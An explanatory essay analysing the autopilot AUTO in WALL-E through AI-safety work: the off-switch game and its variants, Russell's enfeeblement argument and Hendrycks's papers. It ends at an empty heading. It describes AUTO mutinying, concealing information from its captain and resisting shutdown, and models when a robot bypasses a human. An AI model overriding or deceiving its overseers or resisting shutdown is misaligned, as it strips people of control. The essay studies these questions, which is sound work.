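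AUTO reveals a top-secret message because its captain orders it to, but a minute later it refuses his order to break the ban on returning to Earth. It evidently ranks the captain's orders above secrecy but below the directive not to return.

The captain argues that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant proves the chief executive wrong. AUTO quotes the order back to him and assures him that people will survive on the Axiom. The captain shouts that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live. AUTO answers that it must follow its directive, and when he orders the ship home anyway, AUTO mutinies. Later, it tips the ship over, endangering the thousands of people it had promised would survive aboard.

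The captain ends the fight with a manual switch on AUTO's column. He notices the switch only because he flinches from AUTO's taser and looks up. AUTO had full control of the ship for 695 years and never removed the switch. A machine that planned further ahead might well have done so, so the film gives little reason to expect that a real override would survive.

AUTO resembles HAL 9000 in more than its red eye. In *2001*, HAL knows the secret purpose of the mission, while the two astronauts who are awake do not. It reports a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be working, and it attacks the crew when they plan to disconnect it. One of the two astronauts then shuts it down by hand. But HAL has a gentle human voice and pleads as it loses its mind, so viewers wonder whether it is afraid. AUTO speaks nearly every line in the same flat, synthetic voice, which suits a character that nobody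 can persuade. Pixar doesn't make AUTO entirely emotionless, though. In the screenplay, it panics when the captain grabs it and cries out when he reaches the switch.

### Is AUTO disobedient or too obedient?

AUTO overrides the captain's orders and puts human lives at stake, as Ghaffar (2022) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)*. Ghaffar warns against giving robots full autonomy but leaves out who gave it to AUTO. The paper also says that a human takes better precautions than a robot to save fellow human beings, but in this story a human decided that it would be easier to leave everybody in space. Anyone who concludes from the film that autopilots should be more obedient needs to say whom they should obey.

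AUTO can also be described, accurately, as obeying a dead superior over a living one. This makes its behaviour look more normal, since a ship's captain can't usually cancel an order from the head of the government that owns the ship. But nobody who could cancel this order is still alive, and the Axiom has no procedure for revising it. People often follow the instructions of the dead, in wills and constitutions, and this mostly works because somebody living can revise them. In English and American law, for example, a court can redirect a charitable gift once its original purpose has become impossible.

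Even so, the chief executive's death can't be the whole problem. If he had lived until 2805 and repeated his order without looking at the plant, AUTO would have been obeying a living superior, but the passengers would have been no better off. And if Earth had still been poisonous, the passengers would have been lucky that AUTO followed the dead executive's order instead of the captain, who was eager to return after seeing pictures of farms.

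Both cases depend on whether the reason for the order still holds, so the best of the three descriptions is that AUTO follows an order whose reason has lapsed. This needs some qualification, because the chief executive gave two reasons, and the second, that staying in space is easier, still holds. One seedling is also weak evidence that thousands of people could live on a planet that EVE's recordings show as a wasteland, so a careful autopilot might have asked for a second probe before agreeing to land.

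In the finished film, AUTO never considers whether Earth has recovered, and its answer implies that no discovery about Earth would make any difference. Disputing the evidence would have shown that evidence could change its mind, but AUTO doesn't dispute it. Stanton cut a scene that might have made AUTO look more thoughtful, in which it took the plant to a room resembling a brain and watched videos of the cleanup failing over the years. He wanted to keep some mystery about why the plant had disappeared.

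### Machines that are certain of their objective

Russell gives a general explanation for this kind of refusal in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He argues that nearly all AI research has followed a "standard model" in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If people shout at such a machine to stop because it is destroying the world, their shouting doesn't count as a reason to stop, since the plan is still the best one for the objective.

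AUTO fits this description, but not perfectly. Russell points out that many machines trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training process rewards some actions over others, contain no representation of their objective, so they cannot consider whether it is the wrong one. AUTO has its order on file and can play it back, so it could question the order, but it doesn't.

Russell would replace the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which he says include people's wish not to become enfeebled. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. It learns about them mainly from what people do.

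An autopilot built on these principles would treat the recording as evidence of what one man wanted in 2110, given what he believed at the time. It would treat the captain's order as much more recent evidence. 80,000 Hours introduces the interview with an everyday example. Somebody who asks for a cup of coffee presumably believes that a place nearby sells it at a reasonable price. If none does, the machine should come back and check instead of travelling hundreds of miles to buy one. The chief executive told the autopilots to stay away because he believed that Earth could no longer support life. AUTO keeps following his order even after learning that this may no longer be true.

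### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this reasoning into mathematics. Russell was one of the four authors. The game has two players, a human and a robot that aims to do whatever is best for the human. The robot is considering an action worth some amount u to her. She knows u, but the robot has only a range of possibilities with a probability for each. It moves first and has three options:

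- It can act at once, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only if u is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields u when u is positive and 0 when it is negative, or max(u, 0) for short. A robot that doesn't ask has to make one choice to cover every possibility, and the most it can expect is the larger of u's average and 0. Writing E for the average over all the possibilities, the result is

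E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The proof is that for any u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, and taking averages doesn't change that. If the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm, deferring is strictly better.

A robot can gain by asking its owner first even when it is fairly sure what she wants. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells Russell's example of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The hotel could be worth anything from -40 to 60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If the range is instead -10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is then worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth slightly more, at 40.5.

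The robot benefits because it learns something about u from the human's choice. If lightning hit the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing, and leaving the outcome to the lightning would never beat the better of its other two options. A machine with a fixed objective likewise has nothing to learn from a human who reaches for the switch, and being off would stop it from finishing its task. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Such a machine could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct.

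### The game aboard the Axiom

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose returning to Earth is worth 0. Blocking the return is worth +100 if Earth is toxic, because it saves everyone's life, and -50 if Earth is habitable, because it strands them in space for no reason.

Suppose AUTO thinks there is a 60% chance that Earth is toxic. Blocking is then worth 0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 50 = 40. If AUTO defers to a captain who knows the truth, the ship stays away when Earth is toxic and goes home when it isn't, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. So AUTO should let the captain decide, even though it believes blocking is probably right.

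At 100% certainty, blocking and deferring are both worth 100, so AUTO gains nothing by asking. AUTO is effectively in this position in the film, even though it doesn't say that Earth is certainly toxic. It is certain that the ship must stay away whatever Earth is like, which has the same effect in the game.

Real captains make mistakes. If this one picks the worse option with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 100 × (1 - e) - 0.4 × 50 × e, which simplifies to 60 - 80e. That falls below 40 once e is more than 0.25, so AUTO should overrule a captain who is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The more confident AUTO is, the fewer mistakes it should put up with:

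| Chance that Earth is toxic | Value of blocking | Value of deferring to a perfectly informed captain | Captain's error rate above which blocking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 25% |
| 90% | 85 | 90 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 98.5 | 99 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last row as a general result. A robot that is certain what is best should defer only to a human who never gets it wrong. So a machine can lock up its captain without malice, simply because it is certain what is best and the captain is fallible.

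The plant should have changed this calculation. If it had lowered AUTO's estimate of the chance of toxicity to 20%, blocking would have been worth -20, which is worse than simply going home. Deferring to a captain who knows the truth would have been worth 20, so AUTO's best choice would still have been to let him decide.

### What an enfeebled captain does to the argument

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible designer wouldn't give so young a passenger an obvious way to turn the car off, because the car has a clear task and the toddler is very likely to make a bad decision. The comparison fits the Axiom's passengers, Pixar's "big babies." They add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The captain's ignorance might therefore give AUTO a reason to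 overrule him, but his weak legs don't.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that uncertainty alone will keep machines under control. Even a well-designed autopilot, unsure what people want and trying to find out, would have less reason to defer to them as they became worse at deciding. If it then made more of their decisions for them, they would get less practice and presumably become worse still. This spiral is an inference from the game, not a result of it, because the game covers a single decision and takes the human's error rate as given.

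Whether AUTO should defer to the captain depends on which mistakes he makes, as well as how often he makes them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human be more reliable in some situations than in others. In the illustration, if the captain's only possible mistake were to insist on going home when Earth is toxic, deferring to him would be worth 60 - 60e, and AUTO should stop deferring once he would make that mistake more than a third of the time. If his only possible mistake were to agree to stay away when Earth is habitable, deferring to him would be worth 60 - 20e, which never falls below 40. Even if he approved everything AUTO proposed, asking him would make no difference, since the ship would stay away either way.

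A captain can therefore weaken an autopilot's reason to defer to him by being too passive or by being determined to do the wrong thing, and AUTO's captain could look like both. On the bridge, he consented passively, with an "Uh." By the end, he wants to land everybody on a planet he has only just started reading about, and an autopilot that knew nothing else about him might reasonably hesitate.

But AUTO helped keep him ignorant by hiding the recording and switching off his lesson about Earth. The 25% threshold gives a captain very little protection if the machine can raise his error rate and then cite his errors as grounds for overruling him. An autopilot that deferred safely would have shown him the recording on his first day in command.

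### Objections to the game's assumptions

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a perfectly rational human isn't always worth consulting. Russell co-wrote this paper too.

In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code for version 1.0 is worth 3 on that version and -1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running code for version 2.0 is worth 5 on that version but -5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

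If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, her best option is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that shares her goals entirely will sometimes bypass her, simply because it knows something she doesn't.

Garber and colleagues also show that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make the decision alone. This counts against AUTO's refusal to go home, because by then the captain has seen the plant, EVE's recordings of Earth and the secret message, so he knows at least as much about the state of the planet as AUTO appears to. If he is also rational and wants the same thing as AUTO, AUTO loses nothing by letting him decide. Giving a human only part of the missing information is less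 reliable, since in some of the paper's cases a better-informed human or a less-informed AI leads the AI to defer less often.

AUTO and the captain probably don't want the same thing. The original game assumes that both players receive the same payoffs, an assumption that Garber and colleagues credit Carey with relaxing in 2018. AUTO offers the captain survival, but he says he wants something more. If AUTO cares only about keeping people alive, it could be unsure about the state of the planet and still refuse to hand the decision to someone willing to risk lives for a better way of living. To make AUTO defer, its designers would have to make it unsure about what people value as well as about the facts.

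The original game also assumes that asking has no drawbacks. Garber and colleagues say Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results depend on this assumption. A surgical robot or a trading program may not have time to ask. AUTO does, since its captain sleeps one floor below the bridge and the ship has had no urgent deadline in seven centuries.

Neth questions whether a robot would have reason to ask at all. The game relies on the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximizes average value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer a more cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, but such a machine can rationally avoid information because it might be misled. Also, no real computer can always update perfectly, and a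 machine that knows it might update badly can have reason to turn down free evidence.

His second objection is that the robot may misunderstand the answer, for instance because a noisy connection turns a yes into a no. A robot that is already confident gains little by asking, so even rare mistakes can cancel the benefit. In the hotel example where asking is worth 40.5 and not asking is worth 40, mishearing the owner just over 1% of the time would be enough.

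I find the second objection more worrying than the first because it doesn't require an unusual theory of rationality. Every real channel between people and machines has some noise, and very confident robots would be the hardest to stop. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing average value. The theorem describes a machine people might try to build, and we can't predict from it alone what existing systems will do.

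Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. They also warn against making machines as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no information about what people want is useless to them. An autopilot that woke the captain over every course correction would be safe in one sense, but so disruptive that he would soon tell it to stop asking.

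Good's theorem assumes that asking a person a question doesn't change what they want. Neth mentions this assumption only briefly, but it may matter most on the Axiom. Neth points out that a robot's proposal might change what the person wants, and that a machine could have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. If the ship raised its captains to want only the life they already had, it could ask their permission every day and they would never refuse.

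## What does Stuart Russell mean by enfeeblement, and how does he use the film?

Russell described enfeeblement to 80,000 Hours as people depending on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities and autonomy. He thinks this would remain a problem even if his proposed design for AI worked. Under that design, a machine is uncertain about what people want and defers to them, which is supposed to avoid refusals like AUTO's.

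Russell (2019) makes his argument about enfeeblement on the last three pages of the main text of *Human Compatible*, in a chapter called "Problem Solved?" By then he has explained how to build machines that people can control, but two dangers remain. Criminals could build machines that don't follow this design, and other people could let the controllable ones do too much.

Russell writes in this passage that if people stopped handing their civilization on to their children, they would become "passengers in a cruise ship run by machines", on a cruise with no end, "exactly as envisaged in the film WALL-E." The index lists the film only on that page. Russell doesn't mention AUTO, the captain or the return to Earth there.

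### How the chain of teaching could break

The cruise ship comes at the end of an argument about education, which runs as follows:

1. Each generation has to learn its civilization afresh. Books store knowledge, but a book does nothing until somebody reads and understands it.
2. People have put an enormous effort into this. Russell estimates it at about a trillion person-years of learning and teaching, where a person-year is one year of one person's time.
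3. They made the effort largely because they had to. Without it, he told the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics organization in New York, civilization would have collapsed within a generation.
4. Machines may remove that need, because they could use the knowledge as well as store it, and so run the civilization by themselves.
5. People may then stop teaching and learning, and would find it very hard to start again.

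Russell argues that people could become enfeebled even if nobody builds a hostile machine or gives a good one the wrong instructions. His argument is a forecast about AI capable of running everything, which he expects to arrive, and it isn't evidence that today's software is making anyone helpless.

The last step is the easiest to doubt, because people learn plenty of things they don't need. Millions still play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Russell gave a partial answer when he told 80,000 Hours that scientific curiosity isn't natural. He pointed to stories of children who grew up alone in the wild, who pick up some survival skills but don't write poetry or try to learn more about physics. In his view, a culture produces curious people by rewarding them with grades, accolades and Nobel Prizes, mostly because it needs competent people. He thinks this arrangement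 might decay very rapidly once that need disappears.

The wild children are poor evidence for this. They grew up without language or company, whereas children in an automated society could have both, and any book they wanted. Chess is a better test, and it counts somewhat against Russell. But people play chess because they enjoy it, and a society that wanted to supervise its machines would also need people to keep up with subjects few would study for fun, such as drainage and tax law.

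### Where the trillion comes from

Russell gives no source for the trillion person-years, and he doesn't show his working. The figure is easy to reconstruct, though. He says that more than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, and if each of them spent ten years learning or teaching, the total is

100 billion people × 10 years = 1 trillion person-years.

The online notes to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* allow a rough check, because they put the total time lived by all humans so far at 3.7 trillion years. Russell's trillion implies that people have spent about 27% of their lives keeping civilization going. Many of the 100 billion died as small children, so the survivors would have had to spend more time on it. If only half of the 100 billion lived long enough to learn and teach, they would have needed 20 years each, which is plausible for a childhood spent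 learning and some years spent raising children. The true figure could easily be half or double Russell's without changing his argument.

He told the World Economic Forum that these years form an unbroken chain going back tens of thousands of generations. That is probably too many for our own species, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or 12,000 generations at 25 years each. He would need to include earlier human species to reach tens of thousands.

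It is less clear what would be lost if the chain broke. Russell writes that a trillion years of cumulative learning would, in a real sense, be gone. But people spent most of those years relearning what their parents already knew, such as how to talk, cook and count, so the figure measures the effort of passing knowledge on and is a poor guide to how much knowledge there is. In Russell's scenario, the machines would also still have the knowledge. People would no longer understand it, but anyone who wanted to learn it again could ask the machines.

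So if the loss is hard to reverse, it must be mainly because nobody wants to reverse it. The Axiom's captain, for example, had never thought to ask his computer about Earth.

The chain could also break gradually. Suppose each generation passed on 90% of what it had learned, a figure invented for illustration. After the 28 generations that fit into the Axiom's 700 years, about 5% would be left. Each generation would have lost only a tenth of what the previous one knew, and might reasonably have thought that nobody used that part.

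### Why machines that do what people want don't solve it

Russell himself raises the objection that people care about being competent and running their own lives, so machines that understood human preferences would surely not let them become helpless. He agrees that well-designed machines might insist that people stay in charge. "In other words, machines will say no," he writes. But he worries that people, whom he calls myopic and lazy, would disagree with them.

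Russell compares enfeeblement to the tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder sharing a pasture gains by adding one more animal, but if they all do, the animals eat the pasture bare. People could collectively stop learning in the same way, because each person's years of study make almost no difference to whether humanity can still govern itself.

Russell describes this in words, but a small model shows how it works. Suppose there are N people, and learning enough to help run society takes each of them effort worth c. If everyone learns, the resulting self-government is worth b to each person, and each learner contributes an equal share of it. Each person then ends up with b - c, compared with 0 if nobody learns. If b is larger than c, they are all better off if everyone learns than if nobody does.

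But a single person who decides to learn increases her own benefit by only b/N and still gives up c. If b is 100, c is 10 and there are a million people, she would give up 10 to gain 0.0001. Everyone faces the same choice, so each person leaves the learning to others.

The model omits her private benefit from learning, such as enjoyment or wages. If that benefit is worth more than 10 to her, she will study anyway and the problem disappears. For many people today, wages are probably a large part of it, but Russell is concerned with what happens after machines have taken over the paid work.

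To prevent enfeeblement, a machine would have to turn down some requests for help, even though each request is reasonable on its own.

### The shoelaces

Russell's usual example of such a refusal to help is a parent who could easily tie a child's shoelaces but has decided it is time for the child to learn. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he said that machines that understood our preferences would know we don't want "a future of idle enfeeblement." At some point they would have to stop tying our laces. He made the same point to 80,000 Hours when responding to fears that his approach would eliminate human autonomy. He said a properly designed machine would step in only as far as it could while preserving that autonomy.

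This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his design, in which a machine learns what people want mainly from what they do. A man who has asked a robot to tie his shoelaces every morning for 40 years has given it a lot of evidence that he likes having them tied. To refuse him, the robot has to give more weight to a long-term preference he has never acted on. It might be right to refuse, just as a friend might be right to hide a smoker's cigarettes. But a machine that puts its own estimate of what people really want above their daily requests is harder to correct when that estimate is wrong.

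The refusal is at least much milder than AUTO's, because the man can still tie the laces himself or switch the robot off.

Russell told the Carnegie Council that because we are short-sighted, we will always say, "No, no, tie my shoelaces." We might then try to design machines that could no longer stand back and let us grow, which he thinks would probably be a bad idea in the long run. Competition would presumably also push companies to build such machines, since robots that tied shoelaces would outsell robots that taught people to tie their own.

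People today could prevent this by building the refusal in permanently. Russell considers a similar idea in an endnote to *Human Compatible*. The humans of 2019 might want machines to respect their preferences instead of pandering to the "shallow and ill-considered" ones of the humans of 2099. He compares this to writing a constitution that nobody can amend. He says it seems reasonable that the people of 2099 should be able to override the old preferences if they have thought it over properly, because they have to live with the consequences.

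That is a sensible answer, and it rules out a well-intentioned version of Directive A113, in which a machine would keep people capable whatever they later said. But it works only if the people of 2099 can think the question through, and enfeebled people might not be able to. Russell doesn't say how a machine should distinguish a considered decision to give up learning from a lazy one.

He isn't satisfied with the parent comparison either. He asks whether far superior machines are to treat the human race like a child forever, and answers, "I suspect not." One reason he gives is that children can't switch their parents off. He also rejects pets and zoo animals as comparisons, and concludes that nothing in the present world resembles the relationship we would have with such machines.

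The switch makes people different from children, but it also lets them overrule a machine that is refusing to help for their own good. Another difference is that a parent's refusals come to an end. The child will need to tie shoes when the parent isn't there, whereas the machines in Russell's scenario will always be there, so an adult would have to value the skill for its own sake or for the independence it brings.

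### A modern Sparta

Russell concludes that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical." He calls for a movement to make people value autonomy, agency and ability over self-indulgence and dependency, and compares it to a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. He says this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale and radically changing how society works. He adds that we might need superintelligent machines to help shape the solution and find the right balance for each individual.

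Sparta is a useful comparison because it shows that a society can stay disciplined when others do its work. Its citizens did hardly any productive work, since an enslaved population, the helots, farmed their land, but they still trained hard for years. However, they had practical reasons to train, because they fought wars and feared a helot revolt, while Russell needs people to keep up the effort without any such reason.

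As part of his remedy, Russell suggests that machines might help to change what everybody wants, for a better purpose. This also conflicts with his own objections to changing people's preferences. A few pages earlier, he expects future rules to prohibit software that consistently manipulates those preferences, and one of his main complaints about social media is that its algorithms change what users want.

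We generally think that university and travel change people for the better and that cults change them for the worse, but Russell admitted to the World Economic Forum that we have no good way of stating the difference. Until someone can state it, a worldwide programme to make people more self-reliant would be hard to distinguish from the manipulation he wants to ban.

Russell presents all this only as a direction to work in. He told the Carnegie Council that a major question is how to deal with the lost incentive to learn. He ends the main text of *Human Compatible* by saying that it remains to be seen how the endgame turns out.

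### Forster's Machine and Pixar's ship

On the page before he mentions *WALL-E*, Russell discusses "The Machine Stops," a 1909 story by the English novelist E. M. Forster. Its characters live underground, each alone in a small room, and the Machine supplies everything they need. Russell admires how much Forster foresaw, including videoconferencing, online lectures, widespread obesity and a dislike of meeting face to face. As people come to depend on the Machine, they understand less and less of how it works. Ritual replaces engineering, and the Machine slowly deteriorates without anyone being able to stop it. A man named Kuno sees what is happening but is powerless. He says people made the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now." Eventually the Machine breaks down, and the people who depend on it die.

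Unlike Pixar, Forster shows why it matters that nobody understands the machinery. The Axiom runs for seven centuries without a serious fault, so the captain's ignorance does the ship no harm until he wants to go somewhere else.

The characters in Forster's story lose control without any equivalent of AUTO, because they stop understanding the system they rely on. Russell thinks we could lose control the same way. He told the World Economic Forum that the machine enfeebles and infantilizes everyone in *WALL-E* because people lost the incentive to understand and run their own civilization. That could explain the captain's ignorance, but AUTO was in charge long before that ignorance set in, so the film doesn't match Russell's argument "exactly."

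In one respect, *WALL-E* fits Russell's argument better than Forster's story does. Russell imagines machines that can run a civilization by themselves. Forster's Machine needs people to repair it, so a society that noticed the faults in time would have had an urgent reason to relearn engineering. The Axiom's passengers never have such a reason, because their machines work so well.

The two stories also present recovery differently. Kuno says he has no remedy except to keep telling people that he has seen the hills of Wessex, an old kingdom in southern England, and nobody listens. In WALL-E, the captain's new interest in Earth ends with everyone going home. This is the kind of cultural awakening that Russell hopes for, though implausibly fast. Russell uses the middle of the film, where the passengers are helpless, and doesn't discuss the ending, which makes enfeeblement look fairly easy to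 cure.

Russell has also looked for fiction in which life with superintelligent machines goes well, and he told the Carnegie Council that even there the writers struggle to say what humans are for. His example was Iain Banks's Culture novels. In one scene, the AI in charge of a warship encases its human pilot in foam and fights a battle in three-eighths of a second. It then replays the battle in slow motion so that the humans can see what happened, and they are a bit frustrated at not having taken part. They are spectators, like the Axiom's passengers during the fight for the bridge, though they aren't weak or ignorant.

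### From Forster to basic income

Russell was using Forster's story "The Machine Stops" before he published anything about *WALL-E* in *Human Compatible*. Sam Harris interviewed him in November 2016, and the podcast page (Harris, 2016) lists it as the story they discussed. After the book came out, Russell mentioned the story and the film together to the Carnegie Council as examples of machines looking after everything. When 80,000 Hours asked him about enfeeblement later in 2020, he cited Forster again. The film seems to have been a convenient supplement to the story, since far more people have seen *WALL-E* than have read "The Machine Stops."

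In *AI in the economy*, the third of his four 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell (2021) takes up the economist John Maynard Keynes's idea that people are born to strive, and asks what they will do if machines carry out much of the work. The BBC's summary of the lectures, *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, gives the film a different meaning in a section headed "Wall-E could have been a documentary." The section describes a dispute among economists over universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Opponents call it an admission of failure and argue that a guaranteed income would lead to a lack of striving and bring us closer to the life in *WALL-E*, where robots do all the work and humans are lazy and enfeebled.

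This is a much weaker use of the film than the one in *Human Compatible*. A basic income pays people's bills, but people still have to run the power stations, and recipients can still earn more by learning a trade. In the book, people stop learning because machines have made their knowledge unnecessary, which could happen with or without a basic income. The film doesn't explain the ship's economy, so it supports neither side of the dispute. The summary attributes the argument to opponents of basic income, so it would be wrong to quote it as Russell's own view.

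Russell returned to the broken chain of teaching in a World Economic Forum interview recorded soon after the lectures, and called *WALL-E* a modern version of "The Machine Stops." He also suggested work that might give people a reason to keep learning. He argued that humans have an advantage in caring for, teaching and advising one another because they know what it is like to lose a parent or hit a thumb with a hammer. Parents pay a babysitter $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000, he said, because the surgeon knows how to mend a leg and the babysitter doesn't really know how to bring up a child. If researchers worked out how to improve other people's lives, people would have a great deal to study.

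This is more concrete than a new Sparta, but it works only if people keep preferring human help. On the Axiom, robots run the nursery and give the massages, and the passengers don't seem to mind.

Robin Pomeroy, one of the interviewers, was more hopeful. He said young people have easy access to Shakespeare and the symphonies "if they choose not to be Wall-E." Russell joked that young people had never heard of Shakespeare but could name every character in their video games. Pomeroy's comparison fits the Axiom's passengers rather than WALL-E, a robot who has kept working and collecting things that interest him for 700 years without anyone making him.

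## How did the film become a stock example in writing on AI risk?

Russell used *WALL-E* in 2019, but newspapers took the comparison from the Center for AI Safety, an American group that Dan Hendrycks directs. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) named the film in a list of eight hazards from AI, and the Center put a similar list on its website. In May 2023, journalists copied the website's entry about the film into their reports that AI might cause human extinction.

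### Warnings without a film

Writers had described people drifting into dependence on machines long before that. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a passage from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. In his scenario, people come to rely on machines until they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide." This happens without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it.

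Many later writers use "enfeeblement" to mean something closer to Kaczynski's scenario than to life on the Axiom. When the captain switches AUTO to manual, nobody dies, and the other robots keep helping.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has a separate entry for "human enfeeblement", which it defines as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI systems. The main concern is that if individuals and institutions got worse at making decisions, they could mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. As a safeguard, it proposes continually measuring people's attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health, so that somebody would notice a widespread decline.

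This measurement is more useful than a film comparison because researchers could carry it out, but it only helps if somebody acts on the results. On the Axiom, a series of portraits shows the captains getting heavier over time, and nobody does anything about the decline.

### One sentence in a list of hazards

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their paper to guide AI researchers on existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. In the main text, they cover most of the eight hazards in a sentence or two each and call them all speculative. On enfeeblement, they write that know-how could erode as people delegate more and more important functions to machines. Humanity would then lose the ability to govern itself and depend completely on machines, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E."

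They cite no source for the comparison. *Human Compatible* isn't in their bibliography, and they cite *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, only on another subject. They may well have thought of the film independently, since so many people have seen it.

Their sentence mentions the loss of know-how and then the loss of self-government, but not the passengers' physical decline. The order was reversed on the Axiom, where AUTO took control before the passengers lost their skills.

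An appendix explains in more detail how enfeeblement might happen, without mentioning the film. In this scenario, AI does more and more work faster and cheaper than people can, and organizations voluntarily give it control to keep up as the world speeds up. People become economically irrelevant and find it hard to get back into industries they have left, so they have little reason to learn anything. Russell describes the same loss of incentive, which here results from the pressure to keep up. That pressure doesn't exist on the Axiom, because Buy n Large had already bought every competitor and every government, and life on the ship has barely changed in seven centuries.

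Another part of the paper makes enfeeblement look more serious than that one sentence does. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope.

They call the formula notional, so it isn't meant for exact numbers. They also don't apply it to enfeeblement, but doing so is easy. Enfeeblement would reduce people's ability to cope, which would increase the risk from every other hazard. Taken literally, the formula implies that halving the ability to cope would double the risk from a pandemic or a failing power grid. *ARCHES* raises much the same worry about inherited technologies. The film can't illustrate this worry because nothing else goes wrong on the ship.

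### Machines that do what people ask

Hendrycks (2023) described the film at greater length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper mostly about a different danger. He argues that natural selection will act on AI systems if the systems differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Companies and armies will compete by adopting whatever works best, and Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people and acquire power. He uses "selfish" to describe how such systems behave, not what they intend.

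He brings up the film later, when he considers giving AI systems good objectives as a remedy. He warns that even a good objective could backfire, and his first example is helpfulness. He describes humans who are too weak to walk, get all their nutrition from drinks that robots bring them, change the colour of their clothes when a new one comes into style, and live almost entirely in a digital world.

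Hendrycks suggests that this future "may be less distant than we think." He writes that many people barely know their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps and can't call their families without a contact list. He also cites a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents couldn't spell "separate".

These examples are weak evidence. One survey can't show that spelling has got worse, let alone that spellcheckers are to blame, and forgetting phone numbers doesn't stop people from voting. Hendrycks suggests two ways that small dependencies could lead to a loss of self-government. AI systems might make the world steadily more complex while people become less capable, or events might speed up so much that anyone who wanted to stay competitive would have to leave important decisions to AI. Either way, people would lose effective control even though the machines "would only be doing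 what we told them to do."

An invented example shows how much the growing complexity matters in his first route. Suppose people can understand everything they need to supervise today. If their abilities shrink by 1% a year and the amount to supervise stays the same, they can still understand about 78% of it after 25 years. If the amount also grows by 3% a year, they can understand only about 37%. If it grows by 3% a year but their abilities don't shrink, they can understand about 48%, so people could lose control without becoming any weaker than they are now.

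The film shows people's abilities shrinking, but not their world becoming harder to understand. The Axiom's affairs are so simple that the computer answers "unchanged" to every item in the captain's daily check, and once the captain has a reason to learn, he catches up in a day or so. In Hendrycks's scenario, a captain would find the ship harder to understand every year, however much he studied.

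Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks has a better argument for growing dependence, but he doesn't connect it with the film. People are more likely to switch off an AI system if it's easy to do so. The systems that last will therefore tend to be those built into daily operations, and a system could improve its chances of lasting by making its operators rely on it for their success or basic needs. Selection could produce dependence without anybody planning it. Dependence wouldn't necessarily make people less able, though, since a hospital can depend on a computer system and still employ excellent doctors.

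To protect against objectives that erode human values, he suggests a "moral parliament." The AI would simulate a debate among delegates for different moral theories, with seats in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true. The delegates would bargain and vote, and the AI would follow the result. Delegates who cared about autonomy could presumably trade votes for a rule that leaves people some things to do for themselves. But those delegates would lose their seats if people stopped believing that autonomy mattered, which is when the protection would be most needed.

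Shortly after describing *WALL-E*, Hendrycks uses another film, *Her* (2013), to illustrate the risk that people will prefer AI companions to one another. *WALL-E* would have illustrated this at least as well, because Stanton has said for years that his film is about people losing touch with whoever is next to them. Hendrycks doesn't mention this in his passage on enfeeblement.

### The extinction statement

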